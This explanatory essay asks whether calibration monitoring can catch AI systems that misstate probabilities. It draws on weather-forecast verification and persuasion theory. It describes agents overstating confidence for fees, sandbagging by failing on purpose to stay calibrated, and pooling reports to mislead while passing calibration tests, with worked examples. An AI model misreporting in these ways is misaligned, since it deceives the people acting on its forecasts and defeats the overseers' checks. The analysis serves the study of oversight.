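# Can calibration monitoring expose strategic misreporting by capable AI systems?

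## What do calibration and resolution measure?

Calibration monitoring means recording the probabilities a forecaster states and comparing them, over many forecasts, with how often the events occurred. Meteorologists developed most of its tools, since a weather office issues the same kind of forecast every day and soon learns what happened. The same method can be used on an AI system that states probabilities. Suppose the system tells a user that a bill has a 70% chance of passing. The user acts on that number, and someone records it and, later, the outcome. The question is how much we can learn from such a record about a system that has a reason to state something other than its best estimate.

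People already act on AI forecasts. Alexander (2026) says in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters match or beat the best humans on standard questions, and expects that people who work on AI policy and grants would quickly adopt their forecasts of AI progress if those were good enough. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) relays a founder's account of their system turning $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of AI forecasters with a team of professionals at Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The AI team trailed by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By summer 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to tell from chance. A total score like this ranks forecasters, but finding out how a forecaster goes wrong requires splitting the score into parts.

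### Reports, beliefs and frequencies

An agent's *report* is the probability it states. Its *belief* is its best estimate of that probability given everything it knows. For software, "belief" means an estimate that the system has formed and could have stated, and does not imply an inner life. Outsiders can see the report and, later, the outcome, but not the belief.

*Calibration* is agreement between reported probabilities and observed frequencies. If an agent is calibrated, about 70% of the events to which it gave 70% occur. Meteorologists also call this reliability. A single event cannot establish calibration, because a 70% report of rain is compatible with either outcome, so the record-keeper groups the reports and counts how often the events in each group occurred. A *reliability diagram* shows the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical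 axis. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by meteorologists, explains that points below the diagonal mean the reported probabilities were too high.

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) tabulates 85 rain forecasts. It rained 50% of the time when the forecast was 80% or more, 40% of the time when it was between 60% and 79%, and 7% of the time when it was below 20%. The forecasts were mostly too high, and Brier advised adjusting the scale. But it rained more often when the forecast was higher, so anyone who had studied the table could have used the forecasts quite well.

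The second quality, *resolution*, measures how far the observed frequencies for different reports differ from the overall base rate, the share of all occasions on which the event occurs. In the diagram, a flatter curve means less resolution. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, points out that the base rate is always a calibrated forecast. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and has a resolution of zero. Banks check the calibration of their estimates of rare large losses, but *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) finds that well-calibrated estimates of this kind do not necessarily predict well.

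Sharpness, the tendency to state probabilities near 0 or 1, is easy to confuse with resolution. Sharpness depends only on the reports, so an agent that knows nothing about the outcomes can still have any degree of sharpness.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The *Brier score* combines calibration and resolution in one number. It is the average squared difference between the report $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not:

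$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so its values are twice the ones in use today.)

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three terms. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas. Let $p_k$ be one of the distinct reports, $w_k$ the share of occasions on which the agent gave it, $f_k$ the frequency of the event on those occasions, and $\bar{y}$ the base rate. Then

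$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (f_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_k w_k (p_k - f_k)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}$$

*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the full derivation, which has two steps. Among the occasions with a particular report $p_k$, the event happens in a fraction $f_k$, where the squared error is $(p_k-1)^2$, and in the rest the squared error is $p_k^2$. The average simplifies to $(p_k-f_k)^2 + f_k(1-f_k)$. Averaged over all the reports, the first term is the calibration error, and the second is the variation in outcomes among occasions with the same report. That second term equals the total variation, $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, minus the resolution, which is the variation between groups of occasions with different reports.

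The uncertainty term depends only on the questions. It equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, and it is largest, at 0.25, when half the events occur. The other two terms depend on the forecaster, and Siegert explains them through *recalibration*, which replaces each report with how often the event occurred when the agent gave that report in the past. The calibration error is how much recalibration improves the Brier score, and the resolution is how much the recalibrated reports then beat the base rate. A user with a long enough record can therefore correct poor calibration without the forecaster's help, but Zhu and Ebert note in their teaching material on verification that no statistical correction of this kind improves resolution.

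Real scores look less dramatic than textbook ones. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, put 3,000 settled yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket to several language models from 2024 and 2025, which saw the question and nothing else. For Anthropic's Claude Opus, on questions settled from mid-2025 onward, the terms were:

- uncertainty 0.215
- resolution 0.034
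- calibration error 0.012
- Brier score 0.193

Most of the score therefore reflects the questions. On questions settled by the end of 2024, whose answers the training data could contain, both resolution (0.048) and calibration error (0.023) were higher. The model was better at separating likely from unlikely events on these older questions, but its stated probabilities matched the observed frequencies less closely. The error ranges for the two periods overlap, so the change may be partly noise, but it isn't odd for the two terms to move together. A monitor who tracked only calibration would have recorded an improvement from the older questions to the newer ones, even though resolution fell.

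Nearly every application to AI requires grouping neighbouring reports, because a model may state 63% once and 64% once, and a frequency based on one event is meaningless. Siegert explains that the three terms then no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because the reports within a group differ. Very narrow groups cause a worse problem. If each group contains only one report, every observed frequency is 0 or 1, and a forecaster who guesses at random appears to have perfect resolution.

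### Three forecasters of the same rain

*Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) gives an example that separates the terms. In an imaginary climate, each day is either rainy or dry, and its weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.8. In the long run it rains on half the days, so the base rate is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.25.

Three forecasters work there, and all of them look at yesterday's weather. The truthful one reports 80% after rain and 20% after a dry day, which are the correct chances. The extreme one reports 100% and 0%. The coarse one reports only 60% or 40%, having mixed the two kinds of day in such proportions that it does rain on 60% and 40% of the days concerned. The formulas above give these long-run scores:

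| Forecaster | Reports | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 80% / 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Coarse | 60% / 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Extreme | 100% / 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

We can check the truthful row using the days with a report of 80%. The squared error is 0.04 on the four days in five when it rains and 0.64 on the fifth, an average of 0.16. The 20% days have the same average. The extreme forecaster has a squared error of 0 on four days in five and 1 on the fifth, an average of 0.20, which matches the decomposition (0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04).

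Jain and Perchet then apply a formal calibration test. For each report, the test weights the distance between the report and the observed frequency by how often the forecaster gave that report, then adds up these weighted distances. A forecaster passes if the sum stays within a tolerance. In their ten-day illustration, it rains on four of the five days with a report of 80% and on three of the five with a report of 60%, so the truthful and coarse forecasters both pass. The extreme forecaster fails because it rains on only four of the five days with a report of 100%.

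The coarse forecaster passes the calibration test with a Brier score of 0.24, while the extreme forecaster fails it with a better score of 0.20. The Brier score seems the better guide here. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 70% would carry it on the same days with the extreme forecasts as with the truthful ones, but would never carry it with the coarse forecasts, which don't go above 60%. The extreme forecasts do mislead a user who acts only above 90%, but that user can learn from the record to read "100%" as 80% and "0%" as 20%, which recovers the truthful forecasts. Users can't recover them from the coarse forecasts, which already match the observed frequencies and have lost most of the difference between a day after rain and a day after dry weather.

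### Why honest reports minimise the Brier score

A forecaster who knows the scoring method may be tempted to report what will score well instead of what they believe. Brier worried in 1950 about forecasters "playing the system", and verification specialists call the practice *hedging*. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, by Jolliffe and Stephenson, uses the term for any report that differs from the forecaster's true belief, so it includes exaggeration as well as the caution that the word usually implies. A forecaster gains from hedging if it improves the expected score.

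*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) gives the standard definition of a *proper scoring rule*. A rule is proper if forecasters can't improve the score they expect by reporting something other than their actual belief, and strictly proper if any other report lowers it. The distinction matters because a rule that gives every report the same score is proper but doesn't encourage honesty.

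The Brier score is strictly proper, and three lines suffice to show it. Let the agent believe that the event has probability $b$, and let it report $p$. The Brier score it expects is

$$
\begin{aligned}
E(p) &= b(1-p)^2 + (1-b)p^2 \\
&= p^2 - 2bp + b \\
&= (p-b)^2 + b(1-b)
\end{aligned}
$$

The report $p$ affects only the first term of the last line, which is zero when $p = b$ and positive otherwise. An agent whose belief is 70% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 70%, 0.25 if it reports 90%, and 0.30 if it reports 100%.

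Some reasonable-looking scores reward misreporting. Suppose the record-keeper averages the absolute difference between report and outcome. The agent that believes 70% then expects a score of 0.42 if it reports honestly and a better, lower score of 0.30 if it reports 100%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that under this linear score, an agent always does best by reporting 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to its belief, unless that belief is exactly 50%. They also warn about the popular Brier skill score, which divides the Brier score by that of a reference forecast. If the reference is the base rate of the sample under evaluation, the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. *Value of Adding AI Weather Model Ensembles to a Multi-model Probabilistic Blend* (2026) describes a consensus among weather forecasters to use only proper scores.

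The proof shows only that an agent maximizes the score it expects by reporting its actual beliefs, which is true even if those beliefs are badly wrong. It also assumes that the agent cares only about the score, which may not hold when its report is also used to make a decision.

### Honest error and strategic misreporting

Suppose it rains on only 80% of the days for which a forecaster gives a 100% chance of rain. The forecaster may sincerely believe that a rainy day is always followed by another. This is honest error, because the report matches a mistaken belief. Or the forecaster may know that the chance is 80% but say 100% because alarming forecasts attract more readers. This is *strategic misreporting*, which means stating a probability other than one's belief because doing so brings some benefit. Hedging is the special case in which the benefit is a better expected score.

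The two forecasters leave the same record. The JWGFVR guide, following Murphy, defines *consistency* as the match between a forecast and the forecaster's best judgement, and *quality* as the match between the forecast and what happened. Reports and outcomes are enough to measure quality, but measuring consistency also requires knowing the forecaster's belief, which the record does not contain. The same problem arises with the coarse forecaster, whose reports of 60% and 40% could equally come from an honest forecaster with a poor instrument.

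This ambiguity can create a reason to misreport. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that states how confident it is of succeeding at a task, then earns a fee if the user hands it the task. A user who believes the agent is honest will treat a failure after a confident report as a mistake, not as evidence of manipulation, so an agent that expects to fail can claim confidence at little risk. To distinguish error from strategy in a real language model, Arghal and colleagues tell the model its true probability of success, so any gap between that probability and the one it reports must come from the incentives. Outside the laboratory, the person recording a model's reports rarely knows its true probability of success.

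How much a record can reveal also depends on what the system misreports. It may misstate the chance of an event in the world, such as rain or an election result, where the outcome usually becomes known whatever the system said. It may misstate its own chance of success, as when a coding agent claims to be 90% sure that it can fix a bug. That outcome becomes known only if someone lets the agent try. Or it may misrepresent its ability by deliberately doing worse on an evaluation than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A system that sandbags need not state a probability, but if it does, it controls both the forecast and the outcome. It can predict a 30% success rate, fail on purpose seven times in ten, and be perfectly calibrated.

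## What has weather verification exposed?

Weather forecasters can't change the weather to improve their records, so we can use those records to see what calibration monitoring finds when the forecaster does not control the outcome. Meteorologists have also long worried about forecasters whose stated forecasts differ from what they think.

### How hedging became a verification problem

According to Hogan (2010), it has been known since 1884 that a badly chosen score can lead forecasters astray, and the definition of hedging comes from discussions since the 1950s. In 1950, Brier explained why forecasters are tempted to hedge. They often find it easier to work out how different forecasts would affect the score than to work out the weather. Brier wanted a score that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way, and the US Weather Bureau tried out the Brier score on experimental rain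 forecasts for six-hour periods. The score met some criticism at first, which Brier attributed partly to disillusionment, because the results showed how rarely anyone could predict rain with much confidence.

The US National Weather Service began giving the public rain probabilities nationwide in 1965, according to *Probability Forecasting in Meteorology* (1984). Two years later, the meteorologists Allan Murphy and Edward Epstein published a note on hedging. Jolliffe's *Playing the score* quotes two opposed positions from it. One is that meteorologists should not hedge, because their probabilities should express their true beliefs. The other, which goes back to a 1952 panel discussion, is that we should expect meteorologists to hedge when scored, since they want the best possible score. Jolliffe finds both plausible and reconciles them by using only proper scores.

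This solves the problem for forecasters who want a good score. Jolliffe notes that people who hedge in the everyday sense do it for money, whereas meteorologists hedge to get a better score. A commercial broadcaster is closer to the everyday case, because its income depends on its audience and not on its Brier score.

### Fourteen months of rain forecasts

Bickel and Kim (2008) checked a broadcaster of this kind in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*. The Weather Channel reached 87 million American households by cable, and more than 20 million people a month used its website. It did not archive its forecasts, so Bickel and Kim copied them from the website once a day between 2 November 2004 and 16 January 2006, for one city in each state. Each forecast gave the chance of measurable precipitation between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m. on the same day or one of the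 next nine. They compared the forecasts with hourly observations from a government archive, using the station nearest to each city. They dropped eight cities whose stations were too far away, which left 42 cities and 169,163 forecasts.

It rained on about 21% of these occasions. The average forecast was too high at every lead time (the number of days between the forecast and the day it concerns) except seven days. Same-day forecasts averaged 23.2%, but it rained 18.0% of the time.

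Most of the same-day excess came from a single value. The channel gave a same-day forecast of 20% on 4,930 occasions, and it rained on 5.5% of them. To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, Bickel and Kim put a band around each forecast value $f$. If the true chance of rain is $f$, and the channel gave that forecast $N$ times, the observed frequency has a 99% chance of falling within

$$f \pm 2.576\sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{N}}$$

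With $f = 0.2$ and $N = 4930$, the square root is 0.0057, and the band runs from about 18.5% to 21.5%. If the forecasts had been calibrated, it would have rained on between 910 and 1,060 of these occasions, but it rained on about 270.

The formula treats the forecasts as independent, but one storm can hit both Baltimore and Trenton, so the real band is wider. This doesn't explain the channel's result, because 5.5% would fall inside the band only if the 4,930 forecasts carried no more information than about 50 independent ones.

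A more serious complication affects only the same-day figures. Bickel and Kim collected the forecasts at 11:30 a.m. Central time and ignored any rain that had fallen before the forecast, so in some time zones a same-day forecast had fewer than twelve hours to come true. This lowers the observed frequency of rain and may explain part of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because the next-day forecasts had the full twelve hours and were still 3.4 points too high on average, with the values from 0% to 20% again outside the band. The excess is more surprising because the channel used the highest chance of rain in any single hour as the chance for the whole twelve-hour period. That rule should make the forecasts too low, since the chance of rain at some time in twelve hours is at least as high as the chance in any one of them.

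Same-day forecasts from 40% to 90% were well calibrated, so users could take them at face value. Forecasts of 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 100% were poorly calibrated, although a single contrary event is enough to make 0% or 100% fail.

The forecasts had a different fault at long lead times. Of the 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 were for 60% and only 95 were for 50%. The weather alone probably doesn't explain that gap. The channel also didn't know enough to justify a forecast of 60% so far ahead. At nine days, whatever probability the channel gave, the observed frequency of rain was only between 12% and 32%. The eight- and nine-day forecasts had worse Brier scores than stating the base rate every time would have had.

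### Where the explanation came from

The record showed that the near-term forecasts were too high, which values were wrong, and by how much, but not why. To find out, Bickel and Kim asked Bruce Rose, a meteorologist and software designer at the channel. They date the correspondence to 14 December 2007 in the conference version of their paper.

The explanation was mostly procedural. Forecasters started from computer guidance and rarely changed forecasts for more than six days ahead, so the strange eight-day forecasts were essentially machine output. For nearer days, they edited the description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself. A program then made the smallest change to the underlying numbers that would fit the new description. The cutoff for a dry forecast was a 29% chance of rain, and the program seemed to treat all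 probabilities below it as nearly equivalent.

A tool like this could easily produce forecasts that are too high. Suppose the computer gives a 40% chance of rain, and a forecaster who thinks rain very unlikely changes the description to a dry one. The smallest change that fits the new description would lower the probability only to 29%, even if the forecaster would have said 5%. Bickel and Kim suggest the software only as a possible cause.

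Nate Silver's 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* calls this "wet bias" deliberate, in a passage that a reader copied into a discussion at Econlib (2014), an economics website. Silver argues that people curse the forecaster when unexpected rain ruins a picnic but treat unexpected sunshine as a bonus, so a channel that depends on viewers has a reason to overstate small chances of rain. Silver writes that the channel is willing to admit this, and quotes Rose saying that with "zero bias in precipitation, we'd probably be in trouble".

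That remark is good evidence of an incentive but weaker evidence of a policy, since it is one employee's comment as a journalist reported it and doesn't describe any rule for raising the forecasts. It is also compatible with what Rose told Bickel and Kim. The software may have introduced the bias by accident, and the channel may have left it uncorrected because viewers didn't mind.

Both accounts predict that low forecasts are still too high, so we can't tell from the record which is right. Comparing the probabilities before and after the forecasters' edits would show where the bias entered, but not why it stayed. Users can recalibrate the forecasts in either case, but the reason matters for predicting whether the bias will continue. A quirk of the software will probably persist until someone fixes it, whereas a forecaster that misreports on purpose may change its behaviour once it knows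 that someone is keeping a record.

Claims about the missing 50% forecasts also grew firmer with time. In 2008 Bickel and Kim wrote that the channel "appears to avoid" the number. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, say the channel avoided it intentionally because it expected viewers to take 50% as a lack of knowledge. They cite the 2008 paper for this, but that paper gives no such motive. They may have learned it from Rose, whom they thank for helping them interpret the forecasts. In the earlier record, however, same-day forecasts of 50% outnumbered those of 60% by 909 to 602, which fits poorly with a general policy of avoiding 50%. If the channel was worried about looking indecisive, it would presumably have worried most about the same-day forecast.

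In the same study, CustomWeather, a forecasting company in San Francisco, also favoured certain values beyond six days and avoided others altogether. When Bickel and colleagues pointed this out, its founder replied that the data for those days contained no substantive rain probabilities, so the company had been deriving them from predicted amounts of rain, using a method that needed improvement. Both companies' records had unexplained gaps between the values they used. A belief about viewers apparently caused the first company's gaps, while a poor conversion method caused CustomWeather's.

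### Three providers and nearly 13 million forecasts

Bickel and colleagues wanted to know whether commercial forecasts improve on the free ones from the National Weather Service. They collected 12.8 million forecasts made by the Weather Service, The Weather Channel and CustomWeather from November 2008 to October 2010, and checked them against observations from 734 stations.

The comparison of providers uses the Brier skill score, with the base rate as the reference forecast. The score is the difference between resolution and calibration error, divided by uncertainty, so a perfect forecaster scores 1 and one who always states the base rate scores 0. CustomWeather's rain forecasts covered 24 hours, while the other two providers' covered 12, so only those two are directly comparable. The cool season here runs from October to March.

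| Season and lead time | National Weather Service | The Weather Channel |
|---|---|---|
| Cool, 1 day | 0.469 | 0.420 |
| Cool, 2 days | 0.409 | 0.369 |
| Cool, 3 days | 0.329 | 0.269 |
| Warm, 1 day | 0.358 | 0.330 |
| Warm, 2 days | 0.295 | 0.278 |
| Warm, 3 days | 0.223 | 0.199 |

The comparison is slightly unfair to the channel, which had to forecast up to three hours further ahead for the western states, but this does not seem to explain the difference. In the Northeast, where both providers forecast the same hours with the same notice, the Weather Service had the higher score at every lead time in both seasons. The channel did better in only a few of the 54 combinations of region, season and lead time, and most of those were in the West, where its disadvantage was greatest.

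Bickel and colleagues conclude that the channel was not adding skill to the Weather Service's forecasts, but the table shows only that the channel's forecasts were worse on their own. A weaker forecaster may still have information that a stronger one lacks. Testing for this would require combining their forecasts and checking whether the mixture beat the Weather Service alone. Bickel and colleagues do credit the channel with covering 7 a.m. to 7 p.m. local time everywhere, when the Weather Service's daytime forecast for the west coast could cover 4 a.m. to 4 p.m. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, calls this kind of merit *value*, meaning the benefit people get from using a forecast, and treats it as separate from honesty and accuracy.

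The Weather Service had the better scores, but it also failed the calibration test. Its average forecast was 1.7 to 6.0 points too low across all three lead times and both seasons. Among its next-day forecasts for the warm season, only those of 10% and 90% were well calibrated. These errors probably have ordinary causes. The Weather Service's website did not show a 0% chance of rain and usually left out 10% too, so Bickel and colleagues counted a missing forecast as zero. Rounding also seems to have contributed, since a forecast of 40% appeared to stand for anything from 40% to 50%.

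Such small habits become visible because the band narrows as the sample grows. For 20,000 forecasts of 40%, it extends less than one percentage point to either side. With a long enough record, a monitor will therefore find some miscalibration in almost every forecaster, so failing the test is poor evidence of misreporting. The size of the error and the probabilities at which it occurs are more informative. When the channel forecast a 70% chance of rain for the next day, it rained 84% of the time, more often than when it forecast 80%. A user would therefore wrongly expect rain to be more likely on the 80% days.

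By this time the channel's wet bias had mostly gone. Its average forecasts for three to seven days ahead were now too low in both seasons, and its next-day forecasts were too high by 3.2 percentage points in the cool season and 0.6 in the warm season. It is unclear whether the 2008 paper contributed to the change. Bickel and colleagues did not retest the same-day forecasts, where the earlier study had found the 20% forecasts badly wrong. The eight- and nine-day forecasts still did worse than forecasting the base rate, and the channel still favoured 60% in its eight-day forecasts.

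These records are now old. The Weather Company has since publicised a comparison of 24 providers in which The Weather Channel came first most often across 84 measures of accuracy. That count doesn't show whether it now rains on 20% of the days when the channel forecasts a 20% chance of rain.

### What made the errors detectable

Both studies had unusually good data. The channel issued the same kind of forecast for every city every day, so thousands of comparable cases accumulated in little more than a year. Each outcome was known by evening, and the channel couldn't influence the rain or the government's record of it. It also couldn't quietly revise its past forecasts, because outsiders had copied them.

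Even with this much data, an average over the whole record can hide large errors. In the cool seasons of the second study, the channel's forecast chance of rain averaged 20.8% over all lead times, only 0.8 points below the 21.6% of the time that it rained. But the next-day forecasts were 3.2 points too high and the seven-day forecasts 5.0 points too low, and errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out. An overall average can also hide differences between seasons. Following earlier work by Murphy and Robert Winkler, Bickel and Kim analysed the warm and cool months separately and found that same-day forecasts were 8.6 points too high on average between April and September but only 2.9 points too high in the rest of the year, although rain was slightly less common in the warm months.

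Lead time also helps diagnose poor calibration. More distant weather is harder to predict, so resolution should fall as lead time grows, but calibration needn't, because a forecaster who knows less can stay closer to the base rate. Bickel and Kim write that a forecast should come true at the stated rate whether it concerns the next hour or the next year. The difficulty of the task therefore doesn't excuse the channel's poor calibration from the seventh day onward. The sudden break suggests a change in procedure, and it came just where the human forecasters stopped intervening. For an AI system, the natural equivalent would be to measure calibration separately for occasions when it stands to gain from a particular answer and occasions when it doesn't.

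Each split leaves fewer forecasts in each group. The channel gave a same-day forecast of 90% only 26 times in the warm season, too few for Bickel and Kim, who excluded any value with fewer than 40 forecasts. A monitor therefore has to choose the splits that seem most likely to matter, and a system that misreports only rarely may never produce a group of forecasts large enough to test.

The last advantage was having a competent forecaster to compare the channel with. The Weather Service's scores showed how well someone could forecast rain at the same places over nearly the same hours. Without them, people could have attributed the channel's lower skill to the ordinary difficulty of predicting the weather.

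## Can an informed agent misreport and stay calibrated?

The Weather Channel's bias was easy to detect because it rained far less often than the channel's low forecasts implied. A forecaster that knows the true chances can mislead people and still be calibrated. The coarse forecaster in the earlier rain example knew whether the chance of rain was 80% or 20%, but reported 60% or 40% and passed the calibration test. Jain and Perchet work out how much such a forecaster can mislead people, and how much it can gain, when it knows that someone is checking its record.

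### A forecaster under test

Their model is a game, repeated daily without end, between a sender who makes forecasts and a receiver who acts on them. Each day the sender knows the true probability of the event, given everything that has happened so far, and reports a probability that may differ from it. The receiver knows nothing about the weather or the sender's methods, and can only compare past reports with past outcomes. If the record passes a calibration test, the receiver treats the day's report as the true probability and chooses the best action for it. If the record fails, the receiver ignores the report and the sender is penalized for that day. Both then learn the outcome.

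The test is the one the coarse forecaster passed, with a tolerance that shrinks towards zero as the record grows, but slowly enough that an honest sender rarely fails. The sender wants to maximize its long-run average payoff, which depends on what the receiver does. For example, the sender could be a financial analyst who earns a commission when clients buy a certain asset.

### Pooling

Honest reports pass the test in the long run, but so do many dishonest ones. Suppose the sender gives the same report on many days with different true probabilities of rain. The share of those days on which it rains will settle at the average of the true probabilities, so the report is calibrated if it equals that average. The sender can therefore stay calibrated while *pooling*, or giving the same report on days it knows to differ, as long as it mixes the days so that their average probability matches the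 report.

The 60% report shows how to find the proportions. Let $q$ be the share of 80% days among all the days with that report. The rest are 20% days, so calibration requires

$$0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.6$$

which gives $q = 2/3$. The two kinds of day are equally common in this climate. The forecaster can therefore give the likelier report with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3, which means reporting 60% on two-thirds of the 80% days and one-third of the 20% days. Over 600 days, it reports 60% on 200 days of the first kind and 100 of the second. It rains on about 160 and 20 of them, which is 180 days out of 300, or 60%. The same calculation works for the 40% report.

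In general, let $C(p)$ be the share of days with true probability $p$, and let $\pi(f \mid p)$ be the probability that the sender then reports $f$. A report $f$ is calibrated in the long run if

$$f = \frac{\sum_p C(p)\,\pi(f \mid p)\,p}{\sum_p C(p)\,\pi(f \mid p)}$$

Pooling merges parts of the distribution of true probabilities at their averages. The result is called a *mean-preserving contraction* because the overall mean stays the same and the spread can only shrink. Jain and Perchet prove that, in the long run, calibration allows exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the truthful distribution. A calibrated sender always produces one, and a sender that knows the probabilities can produce any contraction with finitely many different reports while failing the test on only a vanishing share of days. These contractions range from complete honesty to stating the base rate every day.

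Jain and Perchet describe the pooled reports as less informative than the truth, but individual reports can also be badly wrong. On a third of all days, the coarse forecaster reports a number on the wrong side of 50%. For example, it may report 60% when it knows that the chance of rain is 20%.

### A financial platform

Jain and Perchet apply the result to a financial platform that forecasts whether the market will be in a good state for investing. The state stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.95, so the platform knows the chance of a good day is either 5% or 95%. It wants users to spend time on the site, and uncertain users stay longer because they keep researching until they are 95% sure. It also wants a reputation for precise forecasts, which grows with the squared distance of its report from 50%. If it cared only about reputation, it would report 5% and 95% honestly,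 and if it cared only about users' time, it would report 50% every day. With suitable weights on the two aims, the platform's best policy among those that are calibrated is to report 15% and 85%.

To do this, the platform gives the nearer of the two reports with probability 8/9 and the other with probability 1/9. Over 1,800 days, the expected numbers are:

| | Report of 15% | Report of 85% |
|---|---|---|
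| Days with a true chance of 5% | 800 | 100 |
| Days with a true chance of 95% | 100 | 800 |
| Good days that follow | 40 + 95 = 135 | 5 + 760 = 765 |
| Share of good days | 135 / 900 = 15% | 765 / 900 = 85% |

A user who invests whenever the report is above 50% makes the right choice on 85% of days, compared with 95% under honest reports. On one day in nine, the platform presents the less likely outcome as the more likely one, for example by reporting 85% when it knows the chance is 5%. The platform would prefer to report 0% and 100%, but calibration prevents this because any mixture of 5% and 95% days has an average between 5% and 95%.

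### The same power as a sender who can commit

The sender's best payoff under the calibration test equals its payoff in an economic model called *Bayesian persuasion*. In this model, a sender commits in advance to a rule for revealing information, and the receiver knows the rule and draws the correct conclusion from whatever the sender reveals. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate and must report the result. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. But the prosecutor can choose an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that an incriminating result means only a 50% chance of guilt, but this meets her threshold,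 so she convicts all 60.

The prosecutor is pooling. An incriminating result amounts to a calibrated report of 50%, and a clear result amounts to a report of 0%. Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's beliefs average to her prior of 30%, and Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender can induce any distribution of beliefs with that average. The calibrated forecaster faces the same kind of constraint. The judge works out the correct probability by reasoning about the investigation, while Jain and Perchet's receiver gets it by taking a calibrated report at face value. Both end up with the same beliefs, so their actions and the sender's payoff are also the same.

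Without commitment, the prosecutor's plan would fail, because a prosecutor who could invent the results would incriminate everyone and the judge would stop listening. The forecaster makes no promise and never reveals its rule, but the threat of failing the test keeps it to the right proportions. Jain and Perchet write that calibration can, in this sense, substitute for commitment. They also show that a large enough penalty stops the sender from gaining by failing the test now and then. Failing might leave more favourable days for the periods when the receiver trusts the sender, but any gain from this is at most proportional to the number of failures. There are other substitutes for commitment. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) shows that a sender who can withhold the results of experiments may still get the full persuasion payoff, provided the receiver has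 a suitable way to punish it.

Suppose an umbrella-rental stall supplies the forecasts in the 80%/20% climate. Renting is worthwhile for its customers only when the chance of rain is at least 60%, so they rent whenever the report is that high. With honest reports, they rent on 50 days out of 100. The stall can raise this to 75 days by reporting 60% on all 50 of the 80% days and on 25 of the 20% days, and reporting 20% on the remaining 25. It then rains on 40 + 5 = 45 of the 75 days with a report of 60%, so the report is calibrated. The stall can't go further, because adding more 20% days would bring the frequency of rain below 60%.

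The stall and the prosecutor follow the same strategy. They are exact about the cases in which the receiver won't do what they want, and they include unfavourable cases in the favourable report until the receiver is only just willing to act. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that optimal persuasion generally works like this. A monitor who knows the receiver's threshold could look for reports that cluster there, although an honest forecaster's reports might also cluster there.

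Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best for a sender whose payoff is a convex (upward-curving) function of the receiver's belief, so such a sender has no reason to pool. The platform's reputation has this shape, so reputation alone would keep it honest. Whether a calibrated forecaster misreports therefore depends on what it gains from the receiver's response, and the calibration record contains no information about that gain.

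### Why a harsher penalty can help the sender

Guo and Shmaya (2021), in *Costly miscalibration*, reach a similar conclusion with a more suspicious receiver, a shopper. The shopper can't see how a seller rates its products, but reasons about the seller's motives and trusts a claim only if the seller has no incentive to exaggerate. The seller faces a penalty for miscalibration, which they measure as the average gap between what the seller claims and what is true of the products that receive the claim.

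In one of their examples, a quarter of the products are good. A shopper gains 1 from a good product and loses 1 from a bad one, so buying is worthwhile only if the product is at least 50% likely to be good. The seller wants to sell as much as possible. If the seller faces no penalty for miscalibration, it will make the most favorable claim about every product, so shoppers will ignore the claims and buy nothing.

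Now let each unit of miscalibration cost the seller $\lambda$. The seller labels half its products "50% likely to be good", which is true if the label covers all the good products and an equal number of bad ones. Suppose a shopper buys a labelled product with probability $\rho$. If the seller puts the label on a further share $\varepsilon$ of its products, all of them bad, it gains $\rho\varepsilon$ in sales. Miscalibration rises by $\varepsilon/2$, at a cost of $\lambda\varepsilon/2$. The label is therefore credible only if

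$$\rho \le \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

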